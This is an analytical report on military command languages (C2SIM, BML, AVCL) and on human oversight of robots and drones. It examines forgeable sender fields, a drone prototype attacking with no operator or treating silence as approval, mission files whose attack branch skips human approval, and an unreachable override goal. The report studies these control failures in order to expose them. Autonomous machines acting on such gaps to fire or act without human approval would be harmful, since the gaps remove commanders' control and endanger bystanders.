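Anyone who oversees a machine needs to know who gave it an order and whether they had the authority to do so. C2SIM has fields for the sender, but according to the GMU C4I and Cyber Center, the standard does not define their format, and a coalition has to agree on unique names in advance. Otherwise, a mix-up like the one over the Dutch brigade's name could happen again. One of the centre's utilities, which submits an order from a file, fills in "ALL" as both the sender and the receiver.

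The sender field in a C2SIM order does not prove who sent it. George Mason's server requires a password to start, pause or stop the scenario, but the manual lists none among the items that accompany an order. The order carries only an identifier that the submitter chooses. This is probably acceptable on a closed training network that outsiders cannot enter. The developers did consider attacks, since the server has an experimental module that imitates cyber attacks on incoming messages. But if the sender field were the only check, an intruder on the network could order 1st Platoon to withdraw, and a robot would need stronger proof that the order came from its commander.

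C2SIM can handle *permission* to some extent. In the invented order, nobody goes north of the railway line without the company commander's agreement. The commander could make movement beyond the line a separate phase that begins only on an order, and a machine following the plan would wait. This does not ensure that a person decides, because a program can also issue orders. The separate phase also covers only requests that the commander foresaw. If a machine meets villagers on the road, it needs to send a question that the plan did not provide for, and someone has to be available to answer it.

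Pullen and colleagues do not mention *rules of engagement* in their account of the three layers. The schema may still have a field for them, since a short paper omits many details, and if it doesn't, a coalition could add one through an extension. Deciding what to put in the field is harder. A code for "hold fire" is easy to define and test, but a rule that takes judgement to apply would probably end up as free text again.

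C2SIM's servers are most useful for oversight after the event. George Mason's server logs every message exactly as it arrived, with the time and the submitter's identifier, and can replay the traffic at its original speed or faster. An investigator could establish from the log that the order to seize the bridge went out at 0430, that the simulation accepted it, and that the report of the explosion came half an hour later. The log would not show why the simulation then kept driving towards the river, because the simulation made that decision internally.

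### MSG-145 and the trials of 2019

A NATO group called MSG-145 tested drafts of C2SIM while SISO was still writing it. The group's two predecessors had shown that the idea worked technically, but had also found that the operational requirements needed to be clearer. Countries in MSG-145 therefore worked out their own uses for the language. The group did not have the resources to test each use in a separate scenario, so it combined them in one scenario where they could all run side by side.

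The group planned to validate C2SIM in three stages in 2019. National teams would test their systems alone and in pairs in May, take C2SIM to CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability exercise, in June, and hold a mission-planning exercise with participants at different sites in July. CWIX was the best opportunity to see how C2SIM performed alongside other coalition systems. OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home*, the download page for the shared software, still offers the server logs from the CWIX tests of 20 June, and orders from that event and from a "MiniEx". Few of the earlier BML trials left material that outsiders could replay.

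In the 2019 interoperability exercise, a US simulation accepted C2SIM orders, but programmers had to write many of the units' responses to those orders into the software beforehand. The developers of the Dutch agents had the same problem a decade earlier, and a better message standard does little to solve it.

The trials were good evidence on whether different countries' systems could exchange C2SIM messages, but weaker evidence on whether the standard was good enough for operations, partly because the people testing it were also helping to write it. Before the validation was complete, Pullen and colleagues wrote that the results "are expected to validate" SISO's work.

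### C2SIM since 2020

In 2020, SISO published the C2SIM core and its military extension as one standard and the land extension as another. TNO's *C2SIM-SERVER* is still based on these editions. It succeeds George Mason University's server and can pass messages among C2 systems, simulations and robotic or autonomous systems.

The working versions of C2SIM are ahead of the published standard. OpenC2SIM lists version 1.0.1 as the latest general schema, but it also lists a trial schema for CWIX 2023 and software that follows another for CWIX 2024. Teams need trial schemas to test improvements, and the server can reject clients whose software is too old. But competing schemas were also a problem for C-BML, and George Mason's server already translates orders and reports among four formats, two of which are versions of C2SIM.

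NATO's practical support for C2SIM is better documented than its formal adoption of the standard. MSG-145's tasks included recommending how a NATO Standardization Agreement, in which member countries agree to use a common standard, might cover C2SIM. TNO's pages identify C2SIM only by its SISO numbers and mention no such agreement. But NATO research groups have kept working with C2SIM. MSG-201 used the trial schema in 2023, and MSG-211 wrote in a report that it looks forward to a day when coalition members connect their systems "simply by turning them on and authenticating".

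For now, OpenC2SIM offers separate interface programs for SitaWare HQ, a C2 system for headquarters, and for the simulations VR-Forces and VBS3. Each interface translates between C2SIM and the product's own data or commands. These products have been connected to C2SIM at least for testing, but it is unclear from the downloads how many armies use the connections in routine training. NATO's groups have still worked mostly on the uses that the officers tried at Manassas in 2009, namely planning, training and mission rehearsal with simulated forces.

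## Robots commanded in Battle Management Language

In the early 2000s, it took several people to control one unmanned vehicle. The US Army wanted a single company commander to lead several teams of soldiers and robots, and it hired the firm Soar Technology to work out how such a commander would give orders. The firm wanted commanders to use "the language of the military, not the language of robotic control theory" (Wood, Zaientz and colleagues, *An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control*, 2004).

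Soar Technology used a language for software agents instead of BML, and modelled the agents on a commander's staff. A tasking agent chose robots for each part of the plan, a coordinating agent sent them detailed instructions, and a monitoring agent collected their reports. In the intended design, a commander would use a light pen to drag a company across a map to its target. The tasking agent would then prompt the commander for the kind of attack and propose a plan. It would send the plan to the robots only after the commander had checked and confirmed it.

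The hard part was turning intent into action. Wood and colleagues explain that people often give a subordinate only their intent, and an experienced subordinate uses what they know of the situation to work out a plan. Software could not do this without human help, so someone had to specify every detail for the robots and do it again whenever the plan changed.

The firm demonstrated the software in a simulated assault on a walled compound. If the force lost a drone, the software detected the disruption to the plan and sent another drone to do the same job. This is the easiest kind of adaptation because only the machine changes. 1st Platoon, by contrast, would need a different task after the loss of the bridge at Alder.

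The project also drew on deontic logic, the formal study of what someone must, may or must not do. The expression "OBLIGATED x y a" means that agent x must do action a for agent y. It names both parties, as C2LG does with the tasker and taskee. Deontic logic can also express a prohibition, which C2LG's tasking rule has no slot for. However, the team had only begun to add these terms to its agents' language.

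### Six orders for three robots

Schade's institute, Fraunhofer FKIE, started using BML for robots in 2010, according to Remmersmann, Schade and colleagues (2015) in *BML for communicating with multi-robot systems*. For one of the institute's first projects, the University of Hannover supplied a ground vehicle that had laser scanners and cameras, could carry 600 kilograms and could drive at up to 40 kilometres an hour. The University of Siegen supplied two small four-rotor drones with cameras. None of the robots carried weapons.

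*Control Strategies for Heterogeneous, Autonomous Robot Swarms* (Thamke, Ax and colleagues, 2013) describes the six orders that the robots could carry out. An operator could address an order to one, two or all three robots. When an order went to all three, the robots divided the work as follows.

| Order | Ground vehicle | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Plans a route on a road map and drives to a point | Follow the vehicle in formation |
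| Patrol | Drives through a series of points | Circle the vehicle and film it |
| Observe | Drives to where its camera can see a target | Circle the target and send live video |
| Distribute | Drives to the road nearest the middle of an area | Each hovers over part of the area and sends live video |
| Guard | Drives to the road nearest the middle of an area | Each flies back and forth over part of the area, taking photographs |
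| Reconnaissance | Drives every known road in an area and maps it | One photographs the area from its corners, the other circles the vehicle |

Unlike the Dutch team with its Kibowi agents, the German team chose one way of doing "reconnaissance" and programmed it. That made the order usable, but an officer would have to know which way the team chose to predict what the robots would do. "Guard" is more likely to mislead, because these robots only took pictures, while in US Army doctrine a force that guards a larger one fights to gain time for it as well as observing and reporting.

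The rules for the six orders follow C2LG, with one important omission. This is the rule for "guard":

```
OB → guard Tasker Taskee At-Where Start-When (End-When) Label
```

Like the other five, it has no "Why", although C2LG's general rule required one. Leaving it out made sense because the robots could not use a reason, but it also meant that an operator could not record one in these orders for a human reader.

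### How the robots carried out an order

Suppose B Company's commander wants the robots to watch Alder village. With invented names, the order would look like this:

```
guard B-COY ROBOT-GROUP at ALDER-VILLAGE start at H-HOUR label-7
```

The place is an area, which the message defines by its corner points. The robots then go through these steps.

1. *Acceptance.* Because the order is for the whole group, the ground vehicle handles it first. It compares the tasker's level in the command hierarchy with the level of whoever gave its current order, and ignores the new order if that level is lower.
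2. *Destination.* The vehicle calculates the centre of the area and finds the nearest point on a road in its map.
3. *Journey.* The vehicle drives to that point. Once a second it sends the drones a BML order to move to its own position, so they follow it.
4. *Division.* On arrival, the vehicle sends the drones a single "guard" order, and they split the area into one part for each drone. If the village is 400 metres long and 200 metres wide, each might get a square with sides of 200 metres.
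5. *Flight.* Each drone's software draws lines across its part, parallel to the line that divides the two parts. The drone flies between the points where these lines meet the edges, which gives a sawtooth path.
6. *Reporting.* The drones keep flying over their parts and send high-resolution photographs to the control station.

The commander has written one order here, but if the drive takes five minutes, the vehicle will send the drones about 300 more. These are all in BML, with the vehicle as the tasker, so a person could read them afterwards, but nobody could approve each one as it was sent.

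The missing "Why" affects how the robots divide the area. The commander may be interested only in the northern edge of the village, because the enemy would come from there. An officer who knew this would keep both drones in the north. The robots divide the area evenly, so the commander has to foresee the problem and draw a smaller area.

C2SIM does not specify whether a new order replaces an old one. Under the acceptance rule, it does if it comes from the same level or a higher one. When a robot finishes an order, it resets the required level to the lowest, so anyone in the hierarchy can task it again. But the end time of a "guard" order is optional. A robot that treats a guard order without one as unfinished would keep ignoring users ranked below whoever issued it, including a platoon leader standing beside it who can see that something is wrong.

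The drones had a safeguard that did not depend on Battle Management Language. A person with an ordinary radio control could take over a drone at any time by flicking a switch. This would work even if the software that interpreted the orders had failed, so it is a better emergency stop than another order would be.

### Results of the first trials

The robots carried out all six orders at a test ground, where one operator commanded them through a graphical interface. Missions lasted longer than 30 minutes without a malfunction or anyone intervening. Thamke and colleagues conclude that a single operator can look after many cooperating systems without being overstrained, provided the robots have enough autonomy.

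The trials support the technical part of this conclusion better than the part about the operator. The team demonstrated its orders on real machines outdoors, whereas earlier BML experiments had used simulations. But the trials involved only three robots, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs or any measure of the operator's workload. The robots also worked from a known road map and faced no opposition.

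The trials also showed limits in BML. An operator could not use it to set a drone's flying height, and the robots could not use it to send pictures, so the developers added a separate channel to the operator's screen. Norwegian researchers later had similar trouble with an unmanned boat and an off-road vehicle. Both could patrol or survey an area by themselves, but the researchers still wanted to give detailed instructions and make small adjustments. They found a gap between BML and the existing standards for remote control.

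Thamke and colleagues thought that either the language could be extended to carry the pictures, or the robots could interpret the pictures themselves and report only what they found. The choice matters for oversight because an operator who receives only the report "armed person" has to trust the robot's interpretation, whereas a photograph could show that the man is holding a shovel.

### The control node

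*BML for communicating with multi-robot systems* describes a control node, a program between the user and the robots that does much of a platoon leader's job. It receives a high-level task in BML and breaks it into simple ones, such as moving somewhere or photographing an object. *Commanding Multi-Robot Systems with Robot Operating System using Battle Management Language* (Remmersmann, Tiderko and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier version, in which a node for each group of robots split an order into BML orders for its members. A separate node for each robot then turned these into commands that the robot's software could execute.

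*Interacting with multi-robot systems using BML* (Remmersmann, Tiderko and Schade, 2013) assumes that users should say only what needs doing and leave the method to the robots. This resembles mission command, except that the robots receive a task without its purpose.

In *Securing area with robots under BML control* (Remmersmann and Schade, 2012), software scheduled the simple tasks and distributed them among the robots. A later system, described in *Interactive multi-robot command and control with quasi-natural command language* (Remmersmann, Schade and Schlick, 2014), tracked the resources the tasks required and used a genetic algorithm to suggest an efficient schedule to the user. Such an algorithm typically generates many schedules, scores them, and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones.

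A suggested schedule formally leaves the decision with the user, but an efficient schedule isn't always the one a commander would want. If a drone can save ten minutes by photographing the woods north of Alder last, a program that minimises time will schedule them last, even if the commander is worried about an ambush there. A user who sees only the finished schedule may not notice the problem, and under time pressure will probably accept it.

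The control node also collects status reports on the simple tasks and calculates one status for the high-level task. In *Smart control and detection feedback for a multi-robot border control system*, Remmersmann, Tiderko and colleagues (2013) also combined the robots' positions and detections, so that one person could control the system without being overwhelmed by "heaps of details".

Suppose the node has split the job of securing Alder into photographing the village, the bridge, the road and the woods. The robots have finished the first three tasks, but the drone over the woods has lost its camera. The node could report the whole job as 75 per cent complete, as still in progress or as failed. All three are defensible, but a commander who reads "75 per cent" does not learn that the missing photographs are of the woods, where the enemy was last seen. Similarly, if two drones each detect a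 truck near the ford, the node has to decide whether to combine the detections into one truck or report two.

Human staffs also summarise, so a company commander does not hear about everything each soldier sees. But the commander can ask a platoon leader what "nearly done" means, and the platoon leader may volunteer that the woods were too quiet. A control node can offer something similar only if its designers let the user open the individual reports behind the summary. A user with three robots could also watch the video, but a user with thirty may only have time to read the summary.

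### Permission, handover and new reports

FKIE extended BML's XML schemas so that robots could report photographs, videos and measurements such as temperature and gas concentration. Users could refit the robots, so "WhoHolding" reports listed what each one was currently carrying. In 2015 the institute produced Robot-C2LG, a version of the grammar for commanding teams of robots. Its controlled language let users adjust how robots carried out a high-level task, which partly answers the complaint that BML was too coarse.

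The German armed forces sponsored the largest of these trials, in which two ground robots and two drones supported an infantry platoon on the move. *Towards duty* (Remmersmann, Trautwein and colleagues, 2016) reports that the robots secured an area, carried out reconnaissance, and used sensors to detect snipers and hazardous substances. As a proof of concept, the exercise could show that the parts worked together, but not how often they would fail in combat. It led the team to suggest additions to SISO's BML standard.

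Robots could also use BML to request permission for certain tasks. This is the most useful of the additions for oversight, because it lets a robot ask a person a question in the same language as its orders. A robot that met villagers on the road could ask before going further, even if the commander had not planned for them. But it would ask only if someone had programmed it to recognise the situation and treat it as needing permission.

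The designers also have to choose how often the robots ask for permission. A platoon leader under fire cannot answer four robots every minute and would soon start approving requests without reading them. But if the robots need permission for very few tasks, they will make more of the difficult decisions themselves. The designers must also decide what a robot does when nobody answers. A ground robot can usually wait, but a drone with a low battery cannot wait long.

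The exercise included several users and showed how one could hand over responsibility for a robot to another. After a handover, the robot has to accept orders from its new user and reject those from the old one. The acceptance rule in the earlier trials would not be enough for this, because it compared levels and would let any user at the right level redirect the robot. A reliable record of each handover would also help an investigator find out who was in charge of the robot at a given moment.

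### Approval and time limits in the Canadian drone experiment

The simulated armed drone at MSG-048's 2009 trial in Manassas had no operator. St-Onge (2010), in *Using BML to Command and Control UAV Systems in a Coalition*, places the prototype at level 9 on the ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 a person does all the work, and at level 10 the computer ignores people altogether. As future work, the developers planned to move to level 5, at which a person approves each step.

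The slides set out what would happen at several levels before the drone released a weapon.

| Level | Before the drone attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator does the work, and the agent at most helps to translate and display the order |
| 5 | The operator confirms the target and authorises the release |
| 6 | The operator has a set time to respond, after which the agent attacks automatically |
| 7 | The agent attacks immediately and then shows the operator what it did |
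| 9 (the prototype) | No operator takes part |

Levels 5 and 6 both show the operator the same question, but at level 6 the system treats a lack of reply as approval. An operator who was busy with another drone, or whose connection had failed, would therefore approve the attack by default. The BML order could be identical at every level, so the commander who wrote it could not tell from the text whether a person would have to agree before the drone fired.

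For an attack on a planned target, the agent flew to the release point and searched for the target. After identifying it, the agent armed the weapon, waited for it to lock on, and fired. The flowchart has no step for checking whether anyone else was nearby. The developers designed a stricter procedure for attacks close to friendly troops, in which the agent would compare its target with the one the troops had identified and wait for clearance, but they did not include this procedure in the prototype.

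St-Onge suggests that agents "may prove to be more reliable than humans" and describes the reluctance to automate drones as psychological. The experiment could not have settled whether agents are more reliable, because the slides give no data on reliability and the simulation used simplified algorithms to imitate target recognition. The reluctance may also have a practical basis, since an agent that skips the check for bystanders will skip it every time.

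The prototype also did not receive the chat messages that human crews used. *Towards Intelligent Operator Interfaces in Support of Autonomous UVS Operations*, a 2011 paper by two of the prototype's developers, Heffner and Hassaine, describes how drone crews in Iraq and Afghanistan relied on chat to coordinate with troops on the ground. Chat was separate from the C2 systems, so units without it missed important information. A machine that received only formal orders would miss it too. If a soldier typed that a family had just entered the target building, a human crew could hold fire, but the agent would not receive the warning.

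### Extending C2SIM to robots

C2SIM's core did not cover everything a robot might need to exchange with C2 systems and simulations. In *A Robotics and Autonomous System Use Case to Guide Specification*, Blais (2019) proposed an example of such an exchange and examined what SISO would have to change or add. At about the same time, NATO's Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence in Rome wrote an Autonomous Systems Extension (ASX), which builds on C2SIM's core, military and land layers.

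The centre developed ASX around a simulated mission in a future city, in which a swarm of drones searched for threats while armed ground vehicles escorted a platoon of soldiers. The more autonomous the machines were, the less detail an order needed. Machines with low autonomy could not avoid obstacles, so a separate planning program worked out a detailed route for them. Machines with medium autonomy needed only a few waypoints, and those with high autonomy needed only the destination.

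An order at the medium level could permit much that it did not state. The drones suggested what to do about an enemy and waited for a person to confirm it. The ground vehicles also waited for confirmation before attacking or returning to base, but they defended themselves against hostile drones on their own, jamming any that entered an outer zone around them and shooting at any that entered an inner one. An order to escort the platoon was therefore also permission to fire without confirmation. This may be reasonable against a fast drone, since a person might not answer in time. But a vehicle that does this is acting as an autonomous weapon system, and a commander could easily miss that because the level is called "medium".

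The centre recorded nine successful tests of ASX at CWIX in 2019, and a smaller exercise with MSG-145 followed. In each CWIX test, one system sent a message and one or more others received it. The tests showed that orders for simulated robots could be sent alongside ordinary C2SIM messages without conflicts. SISO's 2020 standards covered the three layers beneath ASX but not ASX itself, so armies that wanted to use it with robots would have to agree on it among themselves.

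## Mission orders for naval robots with constraints written in

A robot submarine can be out of radio contact for hours, unable to get permission from anyone. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California, argue that people can still supervise such a robot if its orders contain limits it can check for itself. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) gives no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions as examples. The main researchers are Don Brutzman, Robert McGhee, Duane Davis and Curtis Blais, who also worked on C-BML and C2SIM. The NPS design attaches limits to tasks, whereas BML's tasking rule has no specific place for a prohibition.

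The idea comes from naval practice, in which captains have long sailed out of contact with their admirals, guided only by written orders. The NPS group does not expect a robot to reinterpret an order that no longer makes sense, as a captain can, so the order has to state in advance what the robot should do if a task goes wrong.

### Three outcomes for every task

Experience with two early robots persuaded the group to keep its mission software simple. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes Phoenix, a six-foot submarine that NPS tested at sea in the mid-1990s. Its onboard program used formal logic to work out which actions would satisfy the mission's rules. The program worked at sea, but the researchers realised they could not, in general, prove that such a program would carry out a given mission correctly. They used simpler logic for Aries, the larger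 submarine that replaced Phoenix in the early 2000s, and could check every possible outcome of a mission.

The simpler approach treats a mission as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Each state is a task, which the group calls a goal. When the vehicle finishes or abandons a goal, it reports success, failure or an exception, and the order gives the next goal for each outcome:

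```
next goal: (Q − F) × {success, failure, exception} → Q
```

Q is the set of all goals in the mission, and F contains the final goals, where the mission ends. From each non-final goal, every outcome leads to exactly one goal.

Phoenix and Aries did not have the third outcome. The group added it after starting to consider, in the early 2010s, what ethical limits larger robots would need. At first it meant that the vehicle was about to break a constraint. By 2017 Brutzman and colleagues also used it when time had run out or the vehicle could not determine whether it had succeeded. This is sensible because an uncertain vehicle does not have to guess, but unrelated problems now share a branch. For example, a drone about to enter a no-fly zone is handled the same way as one that has lost its camera, although the first may only need to turn around.

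The group writes its missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), an XML language that Davis set out in a 2006 dissertation. An AVCL file can contain detailed commands, such as a list of waypoints, or goals, such as searching an area, for which the vehicle plans its own route. Conversion programs translate the files into several programming languages, so that robots with different software can use the same order.

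### The sailor overboard

In the group's simplest scenario, a sailor falls off a ship and the crew launches a drone to help. *SailorOverboard.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) contains the complete order, which has eight goals.

| Goal | Time limit | On success | On failure | On exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | 5 minutes | Goal 2 | Goal 7 | Goal 8 |
| 2. Go to the sailor's best known position | 100 minutes | Goal 4 | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
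| 3. Search for the sailor and mark the position | 100 minutes | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 4. Track the sailor until safe | 100 minutes | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return to the ship or another recovery point | 100 minutes | Goal 6 | Goal 7 | Goal 8 |
| 6. Halt and prepare for recovery | 100 minutes | Mission ends | – | – |
| 7. Halt and deploy a recovery beacon | 100 minutes | Mission ends | – | – |
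| 8. Halt and await further orders | 100 minutes | Mission ends | – | – |

Suppose the sailor has drifted. The drone launches and flies to the last known position, but finds nobody there. Goal 2 has failed, so the drone starts a wider search. It finds the sailor, marks the spot with dye and keeps watch while a boat approaches. Once the sailor is safe, the drone returns to the ship and ends the mission at goal 6.

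The mission has no loops, so a person can count every way it might unfold. A final goal has a count of 1, and the count for any other goal is the sum of the counts for its three branches. Goal 5 therefore has 3 ways to unfold. Goal 4 has 9, because all three of its outcomes lead to goal 5. Goal 3 has 9 + 3 + 3 = 15, goal 2 has 9 + 15 + 3 = 27, and the whole mission has 27 + 1 + 1 = 29. An officer could realistically read all 29 before approving the order.

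Doing so reveals a weakness in goal 4, after which the drone goes home whatever the outcome. If it loses sight of the sailor, it does not search again, and if the 100 minutes run out, it leaves the sailor in the water. This may be acceptable close to the ship, where boats and other aircraft are also helping and the crew can take manual control, but it would be a poor order for a drone working alone.

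The order does not specify whether exceeding the time limit on goal 2 counts as a failure or as the third outcome, an exception. Brutzman and colleagues' 2017 paper treats a timeout as an exception, but other descriptions of the design treat it as a failure. This drone starts a wider search after a failure but returns to the ship after an exception, so two vehicles with the same file could respond to a timeout in opposite ways.

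Brutzman and colleagues conclude that a commander could use orders like these to exercise mission command over robots. The sailor-overboard order only partly supports that conclusion. The drone can choose its own search pattern, but the order has no field for its purpose and fixes every mission-level response in advance.

### Attaching the limits

A constraint can apply to a whole mission or to particular goals. In one of the group's examples, an underwater search, the vehicle must stay at least 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or 20 metres below the surface. It must also stay 1,000 metres from any vessel it detects. The vehicle monitors these limits for as long as the goal lasts, which Tolk and colleagues said avoidance goals require. If it is about to break a limit, it abandons the goal and takes the exception branch.

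Naval Postgraduate School slides from 2016 list constraints for civilian robots, including clearance to enter an area during a given period, enough power for the task and accurate navigation. The ban in B Company's order on going north of the railway line would fit this scheme well. It would apply to every goal, and a message from the company commander could lift it.

However, the sailor-overboard file has no separate element for constraints. Apart from the time limits, its most important restriction is that the drone must not get in the rescuers' way, and this appears only in a free-text description, "Watch closely, not to interfere with rescue operations". To make it checkable, someone would have to replace it with, for example, a minimum distance from the rescue boat.

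### What the Mission Execution Ontology checks

A schema can check that an AVCL file has the right structure and uses permitted terms. To check whether the mission makes sense, the group converts the file into simple statements, such as "goal 2 has goal 3 as its next goal on failure", and compares them with the Mission Execution Ontology. This ontology describes missions, goals, constraints, vehicles and the relations among them.

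Some of its rules concern the mission graph. For instance, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and no goal may follow itself. Other rules require the vehicle to be able to achieve every goal and identify every constraint, so a submarine without a depth sensor would be unsuitable for a mission with a minimum depth. This check is useful because C2SIM lets a simulation accept an order without examining it.

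The rule about identifying every constraint was hard to write in the ontology's language, which expresses "some constraint" more easily than "every constraint". The language also uses an open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may still be true. If a mission has no constraint on approaching rescuers, the software therefore does not infer that the author forgot one.

The Naval Postgraduate School's programme website, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, describes three queries that the group runs on each mission. The queries list the goals and their branches, find the first goal, and look for goals that follow themselves. Checking that a mission contains the ethical constraints it needs is still future work. That would be much harder than finding a broken branch, because someone would first have to define which constraints each kind of mission needs.

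The checks also do not compare a mission with what its author meant. In the sailor-overboard file, the launch area has a longitude of 121.506 with no minus sign, which by the usual convention puts it in the Yellow Sea, off China, although a comment beside it gives a position at Monterey. The missing sign is harmless in an example, and anyone who displayed the mission on a map would notice it. But both positions are valid coordinates, so a check of the file's form would not catch the error.

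### Pirates and a hospital ship

The group's other three scenarios are harder. In one, a robot tracks a lifeboat beyond the horizon and may lose contact with its ship. In another, a robot protects a merchant ship from pirates and may have to use lethal force. In the last, an enemy hides transmitters on a hospital ship so that the ship gives off a warship's electronic signals.

*PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) sets out the piracy mission in 49 goals. The robot follows the merchant ship, photographs nearby vessels and classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. A human commander must approve these classifications before the robot warns the pirates. If the robot doesn't get approval, it goes back to following the ship. Requiring explicit approval is safer than level 6 of the Canadian drone's automation scale, where silence counts as approval.

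Brutzman and colleagues also require a human to order lethal force before the robot uses it, but the file has no separate goal for that order. If the pirates attack after the warning, the robot moves on to an attack goal described as "Use of Lethal Force is authorized", so the authorisation is free text attached to the action it is supposed to control.

Before classifying the vessels, the robot must confirm its "mission authorities" with the commander, which may be where the group meant this approval to happen. But the file has no branch for a failed confirmation. The conversion software fills in a missing failure branch by copying the success branch, so a robot that could not confirm its authority would carry on as if it had. A log of the checks by the Naval Postgraduate School records 19 such substitutions in the piracy mission. Most are reasonable, such as continuing after a routine report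 fails to get through. The substitution for a failed confirmation is dangerous, but the software issues the same warning for all 19.

The file also includes a goal where people monitoring the attack can interrupt or override it. No branch leads to that goal, so a robot following the file would never reach it. The robot checks for a task update after each round of the attack, but a successful check leads to a warning shot. An officer who read only the list of goals would probably assume the mission had a working pause for human guidance.

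*Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) presents two versions of the defenders' order for the hospital ship. In the reflex version, a swarm of robots detects the signals, moves towards the ship and attacks. In the version with ethical control, the robots identify the ship and ask a human to confirm the attack. The human refuses, and the robots search for intruders instead. The comparison shows where an order should contain a check, but not how often the check would work, because Brutzman and McGhee assume that the robots identify the ship correctly and that the person makes the right decision.

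The safer version may also contain a serious mistake. In its diagram, the robots approach the threat at goal 24, identify it at goal 25, ask a human at goal 26 and attack at goal 27. But in the School's log, goal 24 leads to goal 27 if it succeeds. If the file numbers its goals as the diagram does, the robots attack without first identifying the threat or asking a human. This is probably a copying error from the reflex version, where goal 14 correctly leads to goal 17. Brutzman was still revising the scenario's files in August 2023 and may have fixed it.

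The mistakes in these examples harmed nobody, but they matter because the programme's central promise is that people can check such orders before a robot acts on them. A program could find both kinds of mistake without AI, by listing the goals that no branch reaches and testing whether every route to an attack passes through a human approval. The group's format makes these checks possible, which is an advantage over prose, but its three published queries do not perform them.

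The lifeboat and piracy missions also contain loops, since a robot may have to follow a ship for as long as necessary. Nobody can list every possible sequence for these missions, although one can for the sailor-overboard mission. A program can still check each goal and branch, but the guarantee is weaker for the missions where a mistake would do more harm. Brutzman and colleagues recommend giving every loop conditions for stopping, such as a time limit or low power, and writing these into AVCL as constraints.

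### Three conditions for giving a robot an order

The NPS group sets three conditions that an order must meet before an operator can take responsibility for what the robot does.

1. The operator fully understands how the mission can unfold.
2. Nothing changes the meaning of the mission between the operator's approval and the vehicle's execution of it.
3. The mission consists only of behaviours and constraints that people trust the vehicle to handle.

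The sailor-overboard mission comes close to meeting the first condition because it has few goals and no loops. The piracy mission does not, since even a careful reader could miss the unreachable goal among its 49 goals. A diagram helps only if it matches the file.

A digital signature can help with the second condition. Brutzman and colleagues propose signing each order so that the robot can verify who sent it and that nobody has altered it. This would be much stronger than the sender field in C2SIM, which anyone on the network could fill in. But a signature protects only the text of an order, and the robot could still interpret that text wrongly. When the conversion software fills in a missing failure branch, it adds an instruction that the operator may never have seen. The vocabulary can also be misleading. The sailor-overboard file uses the goal type "MonitorTransmissions" for tracking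 the sailor, and only the description beside it mentions tracking. A robot that went by the goal type would listen for radio signals instead of watching the water.

To meet the third condition, Brutzman and colleagues want robots to qualify for missions as sailors do, by passing tests. A robot at the lowest of their four levels could only perform rescues close to its commander, while one at the highest could use lethal force against an enemy that tries to deceive it. Testers would also try to provoke the robot into breaking its constraints. This is a good proposal, but it was still a recommendation in 2020.

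### What the group has tested

The NPS group has tested robots at sea and ethical constraints in simulation, but has not reported testing a robot at sea with the constraints in place. Phoenix and Aries completed their missions in the ocean, and some of Aries's missions in Monterey Bay had different branches for success and failure. Neither vehicle's mission software had such constraints.

The group demonstrated the order for the sailor-overboard mission as an interactive simulation. The program presented a goal, a person typed in whether it had succeeded, failed or ended in an exception, and the program moved to the next goal. This confirms that the branches work as written, but not that a drone could find a sailor among the waves or recognise that it was in the rescuers' way, because the person supplied those judgements.

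The group also has a simulator, the AUV Workbench, which models how a vehicle moves and displays its mission on a map. By 2020 the group had displayed all four scenarios in it, but Brutzman and colleagues wrote that every mission still needed a full demonstration. They also concluded that well-defined orders let people keep control of robots over long distances, even when an enemy interferes with communications. Their simulations support the narrower conclusion that people can write branching orders that a program will follow. Raytheon, which makes missiles, paid for the 2020 study, and Wu worked there.

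Progress since then has mostly been in software and teaching. In December 2020 a developer, Jon Cefalu, presented a Python program that could exhaustively test a mission's variations and detect loops. He also connected the piracy mission to AI Dungeon, a text game based on the language model GPT-3, whose responses were "occasionally outlandish". In October 2022 *SailorOverboard.xml* (Brutzman, 2022) labelled the rescue mission as a template for an NPS course on networked robots. Brutzman's later project summary, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, still describes the ontology's concepts as demonstrated in tests and simulation, with field experiments to follow.

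### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put the check inside the machine instead of in the order. In 2009, he and his colleagues demonstrated an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it works in four steps.

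1. The governor turns information about the target and its surroundings into logical statements, such as "the target is in a cemetery".
2. It compares these statements with rules that programmers have encoded from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some rules prohibit an attack, and others oblige the machine to make one.
3. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies. It also blocks the attack if no obligation applies, so the mere absence of a prohibition is not enough.
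4. If the attack passes, the governor looks for a weapon and a firing position that would keep the expected harm to civilians within acceptable limits. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

One simulated test was based on a 2006 case in which American forces in Afghanistan chose not to fire on a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the fighters were in a cemetery.

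The NPS constraints belong to a particular mission, and an officer can read them alongside the tasks. Arkin's rules cover every attack the machine proposes, including one that results from a badly written order. If the hospital-ship order does skip the identification step, a governor might still prevent the attack. But an officer reading the order would not see the governor's rules, and might not know why the robot refused to fire.

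A robot could use both, although Brutzman and colleagues at NPS are sceptical of putting ethics into the machine. They criticise proposals that depend on "undemonstrated morality-based artificial intelligence". Their criticism only partly applies to Arkin's governor, because its rules are explicit and people can inspect them, much like the constraints in an AVCL mission.

### When the machine does not recognise the situation

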